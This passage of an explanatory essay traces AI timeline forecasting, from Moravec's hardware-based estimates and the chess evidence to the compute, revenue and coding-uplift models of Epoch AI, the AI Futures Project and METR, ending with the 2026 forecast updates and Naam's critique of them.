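One objection to all these dates is that a fast enough computer would still need the right program. Moravec answered that AI performance had improved at about the pace at which researchers got faster machines. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Budgets shrank and the number of research groups grew, so researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. One MIPS cost millions of dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 on a Vax in the early 1980s and $1,000 on a personal computer in 1990.

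After that, the power available to each program doubled every year, and long-stalled fields began to advance. The first programs that read printed text ran at around 10 MIPS and used hand-made rules for letter shapes. At over 100 MIPS, such programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992 the speech recogniser Sphinx II could recognise several thousand words spoken by any English speaker, using a 15-MIPS workstation and another 100 MIPS of special circuitry.

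Chess programs never lost access to the largest computers, because IBM, Cray, AT&T and others lent their machines for the publicity. The programs improved steadily through the decades when most AI research had little to show. This is good evidence that slow hardware held back other areas of AI, but it is not conclusive, because Moravec notes that the prestige of chess also attracted talented programmers and machine designers.

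The later tests with Stockfish support the objection. A 1994 desktop was probably fast enough to play at Kasparov's level, but the program that could do it came out 22 years later, in 2016. A forecaster who had known how much computing power Stockfish needed would have predicted the event far too early.

The date when hardware becomes sufficient is therefore a poor forecast of when the matching program will exist, unless the estimate includes time to develop it. Moravec, who allowed some time for development, expected the hardware in the 2020s but thought computers might take until about 2048 to match people at the hardest tasks, such as movement and social interaction. Hsu's date for Go turned out well because the extra hardware arrived and other researchers found a better use for it.

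### Compute requirements in current forecasts

Current models no longer assume a fixed doubling time. *GATE*, the economic model that starts from Carlsmith's brain estimate, calculates growth from investment. Spending on chips and research raises effective compute, more effective compute automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. The model leaves out the supply of training data and treats all software progress as a single efficiency gain. Epoch AI, which built it, describes the results as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions.

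The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replaces the brain estimate with evidence from existing AI systems. Its AI Futures Model projects the leading developer's effective compute, including the speed-up from AI that helps with research. It then estimates how much effective compute is needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast date is when the developer's projected effective compute reaches that amount.

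The original version set the requirement from METR's time horizons, which meant guessing how long a task an Automated Coder should be able to complete. The result also depended heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing this assumption could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has eight parameters instead of 33.

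In August 2026 the group added two other ways to set the requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used the revenue of the leading AI company and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer uplift and describe a simple version that works much like the old chess conversion. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift stood at 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The number of doublings is then

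log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 4.2,

which takes 21 months and gives a date of about May 2028.

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the date by less than four months. The current uplift matters much more. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly its lowest plausible value, which would move the date to about April 2030. If the doubling time were ten months instead of five, the date would be early 2030 even with a current uplift of 2.

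Estimates based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. However, the same three people chose the inputs for all the estimates, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but acknowledged that they might have favoured their existing views.

The forecasts have changed quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A larger change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such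 a large effect by then.

All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because growth was faster, not because the requirement was lower. At 1.7 times the old pace, progress that would have taken two years takes 14 months.

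Naam disputes that such trends describe real work well. In his figures, the length of research task that agents at OpenAI complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's benchmark predicts. If his figures are the better guide, forecasters who rely on the benchmark overestimate both the starting task length and its growth rate, and each error makes their dates too early.
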